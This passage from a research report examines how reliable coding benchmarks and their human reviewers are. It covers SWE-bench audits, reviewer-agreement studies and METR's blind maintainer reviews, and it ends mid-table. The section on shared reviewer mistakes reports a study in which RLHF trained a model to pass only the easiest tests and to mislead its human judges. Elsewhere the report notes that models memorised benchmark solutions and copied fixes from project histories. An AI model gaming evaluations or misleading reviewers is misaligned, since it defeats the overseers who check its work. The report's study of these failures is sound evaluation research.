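Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and had a model loosen the parts of those tests that the issue did not require. With the looser tests, 61 percent of the patches passed. But loosening tests lets more patches through even when the original tests were fair. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. The higher pass rate on flagged tasks supports the flags, but the 61 percent probably includes some wrong patches.

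Epoch AI had reached a much lower estimate in 2025. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions of the time had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, or 35 percent. About 6 percent of the benchmark would be invalid if that rate held for all the unsolved tasks. The figure rose to 10 percent if the same rate also held for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved. They settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent.

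They had judged strictly to find an upper bound. They rejected one task, for example, because its issue mentions only negative hours while its tests also check negative minutes. OpenAI's count is still higher than their upper bound, even though it includes no faults from the 362 unreviewed tasks.

The difference is more likely to come from the reviews than from the samples or chance. OpenAI had at least six people look for faults in each task, and any one of them could send a task for further checking. The samples don't explain the difference, because tasks that all five leading submissions failed should, if anything, contain more faults than tasks that one model solved unreliably, yet Brand and Denain found fewer. Chance is also unlikely, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 22 to 50 percent for their sample and 51 to 67 percent for OpenAI's. Epoch AI has added the label "Flawed"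 to *SWE-bench Verified*, its current page on the benchmark, but still quotes 5 to 10 percent there.

### Why three annotators passed what later reviewers rejected

Part of the explanation is that there were more reviewers. The beta-binomial model of the 2024 labels predicts what would happen if six new annotators, working independently in the same way, reviewed the tasks whose tests three annotators had all accepted. At least one of the six would object to the tests in 42 percent of these tasks, but four or more would object in only 4 percent. OpenAI's procedure falls somewhere between these two thresholds, since one objection was enough to start a second check but not to decide the outcome.

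The extra reviewers probably don't explain the whole result, because the additional team confirmed problems in 59.4 percent of the tasks, more than the model predicts for objections of any kind. Selecting tasks that o3 had failed must explain part of the rest.

The second check could remove false alarms, but it could not find faults that all the first reviewers had missed.

Seeing how models failed may also have helped the reviewers. In 2024 annotators had to imagine solutions that the tests might reject, whereas a failed patch is an actual example. In pylint-4551, an import error over `get_annotation` shows where the fault is. This evidence makes reviewers more accurate when the patch is correct. But knowing that a strong model has failed repeatedly may also make them too quick to blame the task. OpenAI could have measured this bias by mixing in tasks that o3 solved every time, without telling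 the reviewers which were which, but it reports no such control.

The standard may have changed too. In 2024 a task could stay in the benchmark if its tests rejected only unusual solutions. In 2026 OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human, which sounds like a stricter definition of a faulty task. But it also described overly strict tests as rejecting many correct submissions, which is close to the old label 2. OpenAI has not published the old and new labels side by side, so readers cannot tell how many of the 82 tasks the original annotators misjudged by their own rules, though the pylint and sympy tasks are among them.

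### When models solve tasks that reviewers call nearly impossible

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, the model solved more than a third of the 82.

OpenAI's explanation is that the model had seen the solutions in its training data, which is known as contamination. In one of these tasks, django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

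OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another Django task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the issue and the fix from only a task's ID.

These examples leave little doubt that the models had memorised some tasks, but they don't establish that memory accounts for all 31 successes. OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one and does not report how many of the 31 the model could recall in the memory test. A model might also guess a name from similar code in the same project. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that nearly all the best submissions solve even though the tests require an arbitrary detail, such as the order of a list. They suggest separating recall from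 inference by asking models for the hidden details with and without access to the project's code, and by comparing models released at different times.

A test can be unfair even if a model passes it. The test for `edit_only`, for example, would still reject a correct solution that used a different name. But a model's success is evidence against the claim that the task is nearly impossible, unless the model had information that the task was not supposed to provide. If models mostly infer such details from the surrounding code, the reviewers underestimated how much a good programmer can work out.

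Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard page last updated on 1 September, with a score of 97 percent. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and must have solved at least 67 of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks. Most of the faulty tasks can therefore no longer be called "nearly impossible".

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended that model developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes whose public part has 731 tasks. People had written extra requirements and interface descriptions for these tasks, which should have reduced the number of unstated details. By July OpenAI had audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI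 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The audit began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

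- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers, trained on the types of fault, reviewed each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark.

No human reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Both percentages are therefore calculated as if all of these tasks were sound, and the true share of faulty tasks would be higher if the filter missed any faults. On the other hand, the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged as suspicious, which may have made them readier to find fault.

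The engineers' labels were also not independent of the software. Each engineer formed a first opinion from the task description, the tests and the gold patch, but could then read the pipeline's analysis or a record of a model's attempt before assigning a label. OpenAI does not report the first opinions, which would have been better evidence of how often engineers agree. It also does not report chance-corrected agreement among the five engineers or explain how it combined their labels into one verdict.

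The two routes "overlapped in 74%" of cases on the categories the agents had chosen. This figure measures agreement about the kind of fault, not about whether the task is broken. The engineers could choose several categories and did so more often than the agents, which makes a match by chance more likely. If an engineer picked two of OpenAI's four main categories at random, one would match the agents' single choice half the time.

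Some categories are also hard to tell apart, so two engineers can see the same mismatch between a prompt and its tests and label it differently. In February OpenAI classed tests for unstated functions as a fault of the tests. In July it renamed that category "underspecified prompts", which makes it a fault of the prompt.

### How far the engineers and the agents could have agreed

OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. If "flagged" means all 286 tasks, this is hard to reconcile with the list of broken tasks from the engineers' campaign, which omits 37 of them. Perhaps those 37 had only mild faults, or a later review overturned the engineers' labels. But OpenAI also uses "flagged" for the 200 tasks that its pipeline judged broken. If the statement refers to those, the counts are consistent, and the engineers agreed with the agents on all 200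 and added 49 of the remaining 86.

Other possibilities also fit the published totals, which show how many tasks each route identified as broken but not how many both did. The table shows the two extremes for the 286 tasks.

| | Greatest possible overlap | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes say "broken" | 200 | 163 |
| Only the engineers do | 49 | 86 |
| Only the agents do | 0 | 37 |
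| Neither does | 37 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | −0.22 |

The smaller-set reading, shown in the left column, is more plausible. Even on that reading, kappa would be moderate on Landis and Koch's scale and well below Krippendorff's lower threshold. OpenAI concludes that its agents were conservative because they found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers but fewer of them. Another possible explanation is that the engineers called some sound tasks broken. Neither the agents nor the engineers were tested on tasks already known to be sound or broken, so the comparison cannot show which were more accurate.

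The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that are too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents chose it in 4.1 percent (about 30).

### Audits that did not start from model failures

A reviewer who samples tasks at random has a better chance of finding lenient tests. The day after OpenAI's February recommendation, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Its author found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, for instance, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one.

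Another task in that audit has a test that is wrong. The task comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, and concerns an operator that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. The test uses a value that is not in the list but expects "false". The project later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests.

The post relies on one person and one model, so it doesn't measure agreement. A commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable, lower than either of OpenAI's counts.

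Datacurve, which built DeepSWE as a competitor to SWE-Bench Pro, measured how often a benchmark's tests misjudge patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a model judge to decide whether the patches were correct. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong patches and rejected 24 percent of the correct ones. Datacurve itself gives the rates as 8 and 25 percent.

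These are error rates for patches, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's 30 percent, which is a share of tasks. One badly flawed task can produce up to 30 wrong verdicts, and with only 30 tasks, a few such cases could change the rates considerably. The figures also depend on the assumption that the model judge was right whenever it disagreed with the tests.

By the same measure, DeepSWE's tests had error rates of 0.3 and 1.1 percent. Later audits were less favourable. *TestJack* (2026) counts 29 of 113 DeepSWE tasks as underspecified, although people had written the tasks from scratch and reviewed them. It calls a task underspecified when the text leaves out a requirement that most models with passing solutions also skip. DeepSWE's own tests may not check that requirement, so they do not necessarily reject correct solutions to these tasks. *Veritas* (2026) covers DeepSWE and two other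 benchmarks and reports that faulty tests were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient. It counts a fault as confirmed only after running a counterexample against the real tests.

### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, published a revised version with Reflection AI in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The total of 480, or 66 percent, is much higher than OpenAI's estimate, but 247 of these tasks had problems mainly with the grading software or its setup. Another 141 had tests that required something the task text left out, 15 had text that contradicted the tests, and 34 had insufficient tests. These last three groups are the closest to OpenAI's categories and make up 26 percent of the benchmark.

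During the repair, 23 contracted engineers reviewed 200 tasks flagged by two audits. AI agents carried out both audits, one of them with a human auditor. The engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours per task. For each claimed fault, they recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and had to justify the verdict by citing the relevant file and line. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, including 26 flagged on the claim that the instructions gave away the solution.

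In OpenAI's campaign, by contrast, "not broken" was never the most common label on a flagged task. The comparison shows that engineers will overrule an automatic audit fairly often in some conditions. OpenAI's engineers weren't necessarily too compliant, though, since the flags came from different systems and concerned partly different faults. Dan and colleagues sent high-priority flags to a second engineer, but they don't report agreement figures for those cases either.

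Their check on the repairs depends less on opinion. One engineer added a missing detail to a task's text, and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This avoids a weakness of the 2024 labelling, whose annotators had seen the reference solution. A passing solution shows that a person can meet the tests without knowing the reference solution, though not that every reasonable solution would pass.

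Models' results before and after the repairs also suggest that missing details had stopped them, as the engineers who upheld those flags had judged. In a task about listing the applications on a Mac, the tests expected the name "Sample", but the original instructions led models to report "Sample.app", and no model configuration solved it. Once the instructions said to remove the ending, all five systems that the team compared solved the task. Before the repairs, every configuration had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were changed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement, because memorised solutions would have helped before the repairs too.

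## Controlled tests of whether engineers can tell correct code from incorrect code

When engineers audited SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had no known answers to check their judgments against. In other experiments, researchers have shown programmers code that the researchers could independently check for correctness, usually by running it. This lets researchers measure how often programmers are wrong as well as how often they agree. The experiments described here date from 2018 to 2024, and most of the code in them is short.

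### Comparing a patch with the developer's own fix

Researchers used to grade the patches from their own automatic repair tools. To test whether those grades could be trusted, Le and colleagues recruited 35 professional Java developers, with 3.5 years of experience on average, and divided them into seven groups of five. Everyone in a group judged the same patches, so each of 189 patches from eight tools received five verdicts on whether it was equivalent to the human fix.

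All five developers gave the same label to 118 of the 189 patches (62.4 percent). On another 37, at least one developer answered "I don't know", but no two developers gave opposing yes and no answers. On the remaining 34 (18 percent), at least one developer said yes and another said no. All but two patches had a majority label. The mean kappa over pairs of developers was 0.691, with "I don't know" counted as a third label, and alpha was 0.734 without those answers. Both values are just above Krippendorff's lower threshold and far above the 0.41 that OpenAI's annotators reached for the tests in SWE-bench.

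The design helps explain the difference. OpenAI's annotators had to imagine every reasonable solution to a problem, while these developers compared two pieces of code, one of which served as the answer key, so they didn't have to decide what the software should do. They often had little to compare, too, because half of the patches came from Nopol, a tool that only repairs the conditions of "if" statements. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) observed a similar effect at OpenAI, where contractors agreed more about the quality of code reviews when they had a description of a known bug to check the reviews against.

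The developers also found it easier to agree that a patch was wrong than that it was right. At least one developer answered "no" for 12 of the 35 patches that a majority called equivalent, while at least one answered "yes" for only about 20 of the 152 that a majority rejected. A reviewer can reject a patch after finding one input on which the two versions behave differently, but has to rule out every such input to accept it.

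Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had gone against the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complex expression, one pointed to a minor difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. Nobody asked developers in the majority to look again, so it's unknown how many of their answers would also have changed.

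Le and colleagues also checked part of the majority's accuracy by running two programs that search for inputs on which a patch and the human fix give different results. The programs found such inputs for 51 patches, all of which the majority had rejected. With only 51 cases, the majority's true rate of missing such patches could still be as high as 7 percent. Individual developers were less reliable. One program found such inputs for 27 of the patches, and on ten of those at least one of the five developers had not answered "no". The programs cannot prove that two pieces of code are equivalent, so they provide no similar check on patches that the majority accepted.

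### How reliable the tool builders' own grades were

The tool builders' labels matched the developers' majority label on 166 of 187 patches (88.8 percent), and on 89.0 percent of the patches where all five developers agreed. Kappa was about 0.7 in both cases, and Le and colleagues concluded that the builders' labels were fairly reliable.

| Tool builders' label | Majority: equivalent | Majority: not equivalent |
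|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 133 |
| Unknown | 0 | 9 |

The table shows that the builders were biased towards calling patches correct. The majority rejected 10 of the 43 patches the builders called correct, or 23 percent, but contradicted them on only 2 of the 135 they called incorrect. Readers of a paper about a repair tool mostly want to know how many bugs it fixed, and for that number the builders' labels were much less reliable than the overall match of 89 percent suggests. Favouritism is one possible reason, although the builders were also grading competitors' patches. McAleese and colleagues likewise found that contractors usually rated their own code reviews more highly than independent raters did.

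Another possibility is that the builders were right about some of the ten. The developers judged whether each patch was equivalent to the human fix, which is a narrower standard than correctness. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 33 studies of how researchers check patches. In one study, 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program. Different text can still produce the same behaviour, so those 45 would not necessarily fail an equivalence test. When a patch behaves differently from the reference, Wu and colleagues treat the difference as a reason to inspect it further. Deciding whether the patch is wrong requires a separate judgement about what the software was supposed to do, and reviewers should be allowed to leave that undecided.

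The high agreement in the 2018 study therefore shows that developers can compare a patch with a reference fairly consistently, which is the easier half of the problem. Their task did not include deciding whether a difference from the reference matters, but two of the three developers who stood by their minority labels seem to have disagreed with their colleagues about that.

### Choosing the better of two versions

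Researchers can also ask engineers to choose between two programs when it is already known which is better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of such pairs, and had 18 developers judge them. Nearly all the developers had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted.

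The known answer came from a different source for each property:

- For correctness (660 pairs), one program was a human-written reference solution, and the other was a model's solution that had failed a large set of tests.
- For efficiency (352 pairs), the better program was the one that needed fewer processor instructions on a demanding input.
- For security (207 pairs), an automatic scanner had found a vulnerability in one program, and a model had rewritten it until the scanner no longer objected.

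The majority scored 84.9 percent on correctness, 74.9 percent on efficiency and 59.7 percent on security. A tie earned half a point, so a panel that called every pair equal would have scored 50 percent. Liu and colleagues also published how much of each score came from ties, which makes it possible to separate ties from wrong choices:

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
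| Tie | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Chose the worse program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
| Published score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Right when they made a choice | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The developers seldom picked the vulnerable program as the more secure one. They scored low on security because they rated 73.9 percent of the pairs equally secure, a result that a study measuring only agreement could have counted as a success. They were much more willing to choose when judging efficiency, and they chose the slower program in one in five pairs.

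The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their scores. None reported low confidence for any of the three properties. They reported "very high" confidence more often for security (19.2 percent) than for efficiency (11.3 percent), although they scored lower on security. They spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, so their errors do not appear to come from rushing.

In a few cases, all three developers made the same mistake. One task asked for a count of lower-case letters with certain character codes, and all three overlooked the word "lower-case". In a security task, all three preferred a program that passed user input to the system's command shell over one that avoided the shell. An attacker could use the program they preferred to run their own commands.

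The security score treats the scanner's results as correct. The programs in one pair differ in how they compute a digital fingerprint. One uses SHA-1, an old method, and the other uses its stronger successor, SHA-256. A developer who assumes the fingerprint is only used to find duplicate files could reasonably call the two programs equally secure. Some of the ties may be of this kind, but the shell example is a plain error.

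The correctness score, however, probably overstates how well developers would do in an ordinary review. The developers could compare the two programs and concentrate on the lines that differed, whereas a reviewer usually sees only one version. Also, the correct program was always written by a person and the incorrect one by a model, so developers could have used differences in style as a clue, although Liu and colleagues removed the comments.

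### Reading code and running it

Developers who run code should make fewer mistakes in judging it than those who only read it. *CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on 1,000 pairs, each a web search query and a Python function from a public project. Annotators decided whether the function fully met the query. People wrote these functions, so the results concern the method of judging more than the faults typical of model-written code.

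Three developers with three to five years of professional experience wrote test programs for the pairs, ran them and then labelled the pairs. Their alpha was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for annotators who worked without test programs. Tests thus raised agreement from below Krippendorff's lower threshold to above his upper one. Each pair took about 34 minutes with tests, compared with 8 without.

One of the paper's examples shows a fault that a reader can miss. The query is how to check whether a folder exists and create it if it does not. A function named `make_folder` seems to do this, but it stops one level too early, so for the path "test_folder/sub_folder" it creates only "test_folder". An automatically written test that checked for the missing folder exposed the fault.

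Annotators without tests matched the reference labels, which came from the tested round, 89.1 percent of the time. This is an imperfect measure of their accuracy because the reference labels are also human judgements. Search queries are often vague, and whoever writes a test has to pick one meaning. "Illegal character", for example, can mean a character that is not allowed in file names or one outside the basic English set. Gong and colleagues examined ten cases in which an automatic labeller had contradicted the reference labels. They attributed three to ambiguous queries and another three to mistakes by the human annotators. Some of the 10.9 percent of answers counted as errors may therefore be defensible readings of the query, or correct.

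Agreement improved for two reasons, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. A test can show what the code does, which reduces mistakes. Writing a test also forces annotators to choose a precise meaning for the query, and those who choose the same meaning will agree even if the person searching meant something else. The two rounds may also have involved different people, which could explain part of the gap.

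### Mistakes that reviewers share

Running code helps a reviewer little if they try only easy inputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten university students judged programs that a small language model had written for 250 algorithmic problems. The students were experienced in Python but were not professional engineers. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

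The students were wrong about 31.3 percent of the programs. In a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. A program that worked on ordinary cases but failed on large or unusual ones could easily pass such tests.

Wen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between two students' verdicts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between a student's verdict and the right answer was only 0.49. If the students had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have been linked only through the right answer, and the correlation between them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation was much higher, which means that the students tended to misjudge the same programs.

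This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that agreement can overstate accuracy. A second student's approval added less assurance than it seemed to, because the second student was likely to have run similar tests. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem (0.59) than with whether the program was actually correct.

They then trained the model to pass those two easiest tests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people approve of. The reward usually comes from an automatic substitute for human approval, in this case the two tests. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct had barely changed. The students' error rate rose to 45.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected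 from guessing. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs the students wrongly approved rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the student wrote.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The reward closely matched the students' main weakness, and a reward based on more thorough tests should do less damage. Professionals with more time would presumably also write better tests. But the same mechanism applies to reviewers who aren't students. If a model is trained on approval from people who check only simple cases, its remaining mistakes will tend to be in the cases they don't check, and their agreement with one another will not reveal the problem.

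### Planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues gave their reviewers more time and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that a model reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without knowing what had been changed. These reviewers had a median of five years' self-reported Python experience, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took around 50 minutes per example.

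Even so, the contractors caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either of the two language models that reviewed the same code, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the contractors wrote fewer comments. The next was that they sometimes didn't know the software library, and the last was that some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers add that some people could surely outperform the models, but that these contractors were typical of those whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

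A test with planted bugs measures only what reviewers miss. A reviewer who comments on everything will catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms, and the models did report more problems that did not exist. The planted bugs were also, on average, more severe and harder for people to notice than a model's natural mistakes, so the contractors' failure rate on them does not estimate how often they would miss a bug in ordinary model-written code.

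In another part of the experiment, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own reviews. They often deleted suggestions but less often added their own comments. Two engineers who start from the same model's comments may therefore overlook the same bug, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers who each started from the code.

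Explanations written to defend an answer can mislead the people judging it. In a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text, each presented with the model's argument for it. After the model was trained with a reward that imitated human judges, people accepted 65.1 percent of its wrong answers, up from 41.0 percent. The participants were not engineers and the task did not involve code, but models often describe why their patches work, and a reviewer who relies on that description is in a similar position.

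## Blind review by project maintainers: would this change be merged?

The reviewers in the controlled tests mostly judged whether code was correct, but maintainers also consider other things when deciding whether to merge a change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three established projects decided whether they would merge model-written patches, without being told who or what had written them. METR mixed in human-written patches that the same projects had already merged, and the maintainers rejected about a third of those.

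### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most recent.

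The maintainers reviewed 296 model-written patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the other 31 for a side check. For its main results, it assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fix. For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent. METR asked them to work as they normally would, with two exceptions. First, they had no continuous integration (CI), the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every proposed change, because METR could not keep it running on such old code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based check. Second, METR asked them to ignore missing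 tests because the models had not been set up to write proper ones, an exception that favours the models.

Hiding the source matters because many developers judge code differently when they know a model wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked 239 practitioners how willing they would be to accept a revision that had passed CI without asking for further explanation of it. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 were less willing to accept the AI-generated revision than the human one, and 21 were more willing. These are stated intentions, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records maintainers who closed pull requests because they refuse to review AI-generated code, or only because a change looked AI-generated.

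METR acknowledges that maintainers may have guessed the source anyway, from a model's typical style or because they remembered the human fix. Either kind of guess would probably increase the difference between human and model patches. The maintainers also reviewed several patches for the same issue. METR checked whether this made them stricter or more lenient and found no sign of either.

### The human patches

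METR resubmitted the original human fixes for 47 tasks, a random half of the total, as if they were new proposals. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches under review, but not that the projects had already merged those patches. They accepted 32 of the 47, about 68 percent, although all 47 pass the hidden tests.

The maintainers judged many of the human patches they rejected to be close to mergeable. They rated the human patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable on average, and they rated about 85 percent of them at 80 percent or higher. That is about 40 patches, eight more than they accepted, so at least eight of the 15 rejected patches must be among them.

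A request for changes is often a routine step on the way to a merge. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compares review comments on two groups of pull requests by AI agents, 2,035 that were merged and 483 that were closed without merging. Comments about documentation and style were slightly more common on the merged ones, which suggests that contributors often fix such problems during review. However, METR's study used the final versions of human patches, which had already been through this process. In 15 cases the new reviewer wanted something that the original review had not required.

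### Why a maintainer might reject a change that was merged

METR infers that the last stage of acceptance is partly subjective, and evidence from ordinary code review supports this. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from the communities behind OpenStack, software for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Between 15 and 37 percent of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. In one Qt review, the first reviewer gave the highest score and another blocked the patch with the lowest, arguing that it should cover more. They discussed it for five days without agreeing, and a month later the patch's author abandoned it.

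METR's 32 percent rejection rate lies within that range, so differences between reviewers could account for all of it. But the two figures measure different things, because reviewers in OpenStack and Qt could see each other's scores and disagreed in both directions. METR resubmitted only patches that had been accepted, so disagreement could appear only as a rejection.

Project standards may also have changed. The issues are old, and a current maintainer may expect documentation or a coding style that nobody required when the patch was merged. In that case, the original reviewer and the new one could disagree even though each correctly applied the standards of their time.

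Missing context is another possible cause. Developers settle many choices while discussing a pull request, as the scikit-learn developers did when they chose a deprecation warning for the ignored "copy" setting. A reviewer who sees only the resulting code may find such choices odd. The maintainers also lacked CI, so they may have raised doubts that a test run would have resolved.

Finally, some of the original merges may have been mistakes. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, lists four merged human patches that fail an expert criterion because of a concrete defect. One added a command to the instructions for Pants, a build tool, but that version of Pants could not interpret the command. A second reviewer who rejected that patch would have been more accurate than the one who approved it.

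A second maintainer would reduce the uncertainty if reviewers simply vary, but might not if standards have changed, because two current maintainers could agree perfectly and still reject a third of the old patches. METR could have partly separated these explanations by showing the maintainers the original discussion after they had judged each patch and asking whether they wanted to change their verdict.

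### One maintainer per patch

The study does not measure how often maintainers agree with one another. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, and METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between the other two. Maintainers could earn a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly, but METR reports no second verdicts on the patches. Because the split was random, METR could have checked whether one scikit-learn maintainer was stricter than the other, but it does not publish that comparison.

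The 68 percent therefore measures only how often current maintainers agree with past decisions to accept a patch. Calculating kappa would also require patches that the projects had once rejected. A maintainer who accepted 68 percent of all patches at random would produce the same figure on the human patches. The four maintainers clearly did not do that, because they accepted a much smaller share of the model-written patches.

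In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), two annotators independently coded each of 717 pull requests by AI agents and agreed closely on whether a failure was the agent's fault (kappa about 0.90). They were interpreting records of decisions that other people had made, so their agreement is not evidence that two maintainers would have made the same decision.

### How far the maintainers' verdicts fell below the test results

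METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a score of 100 percent means the maintainers accepted as many of its patches as of the merged human ones. After this adjustment, the models' average score is 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. These two gaps imply the following averages across the five models:

| | Share of tasks |
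|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | about 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | about 23% |
| Accepted by maintainers, divided by 0.68 | about 34% |

Among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about 40 percent of the model-written ones and 68 percent of the human ones. Dividing 40 by 68 to adjust for the human acceptance rate gives 59 percent, so about 41 percent of the models' test-passing patches would still not be merged. METR describes this share as "roughly half" in its summary.

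Maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain the difference. If a patch counts as successful when the maintainer rated it at least 80 percent of the way to mergeable, about 59 percent of the models' test-passing patches succeed, compared with 85 percent of the human ones. The human patches lead by 25 to 30 points on either measure.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it means the maintainers' approval. The exact values are doubtful because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, and the task lengths are the SWE-bench annotators' estimates. METR considers only the large difference between the two horizons robust.

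The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so readers cannot tell whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was stricter than most pytest maintainers.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This may exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. In a side check of 31 failing patches across 27 issues, METR found that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one issue. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent. If maintainers would accept 19 percent of all failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 12 points.

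### Does dividing by 0.68 remove the noise?

METR's adjusted score is sound as a comparison with human patches. It is tempting to go further and read it as the share of patches that are truly mergeable, but that requires more assumptions. Let q be the share of patches that are mergeable, s the rate at which maintainers accept those, and f the rate at which they accept the rest. Then:

observed acceptance = s × q + f × (1 − q)

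Solving for q gives:

q = (observed acceptance − f) / (s − f)

Dividing by s gives the right answer only if f is 0, meaning that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. In METR's example, a model's observed rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent after the adjustment. The table assumes that s is 0.68 and shows what happens to this example, and to the 40 percent average for test-passing patches, if maintainers sometimes accept bad patches.

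| Acceptance rate for unmergeable patches (f) | Mergeable share if 34% are accepted | Mergeable share if 40% are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59% |
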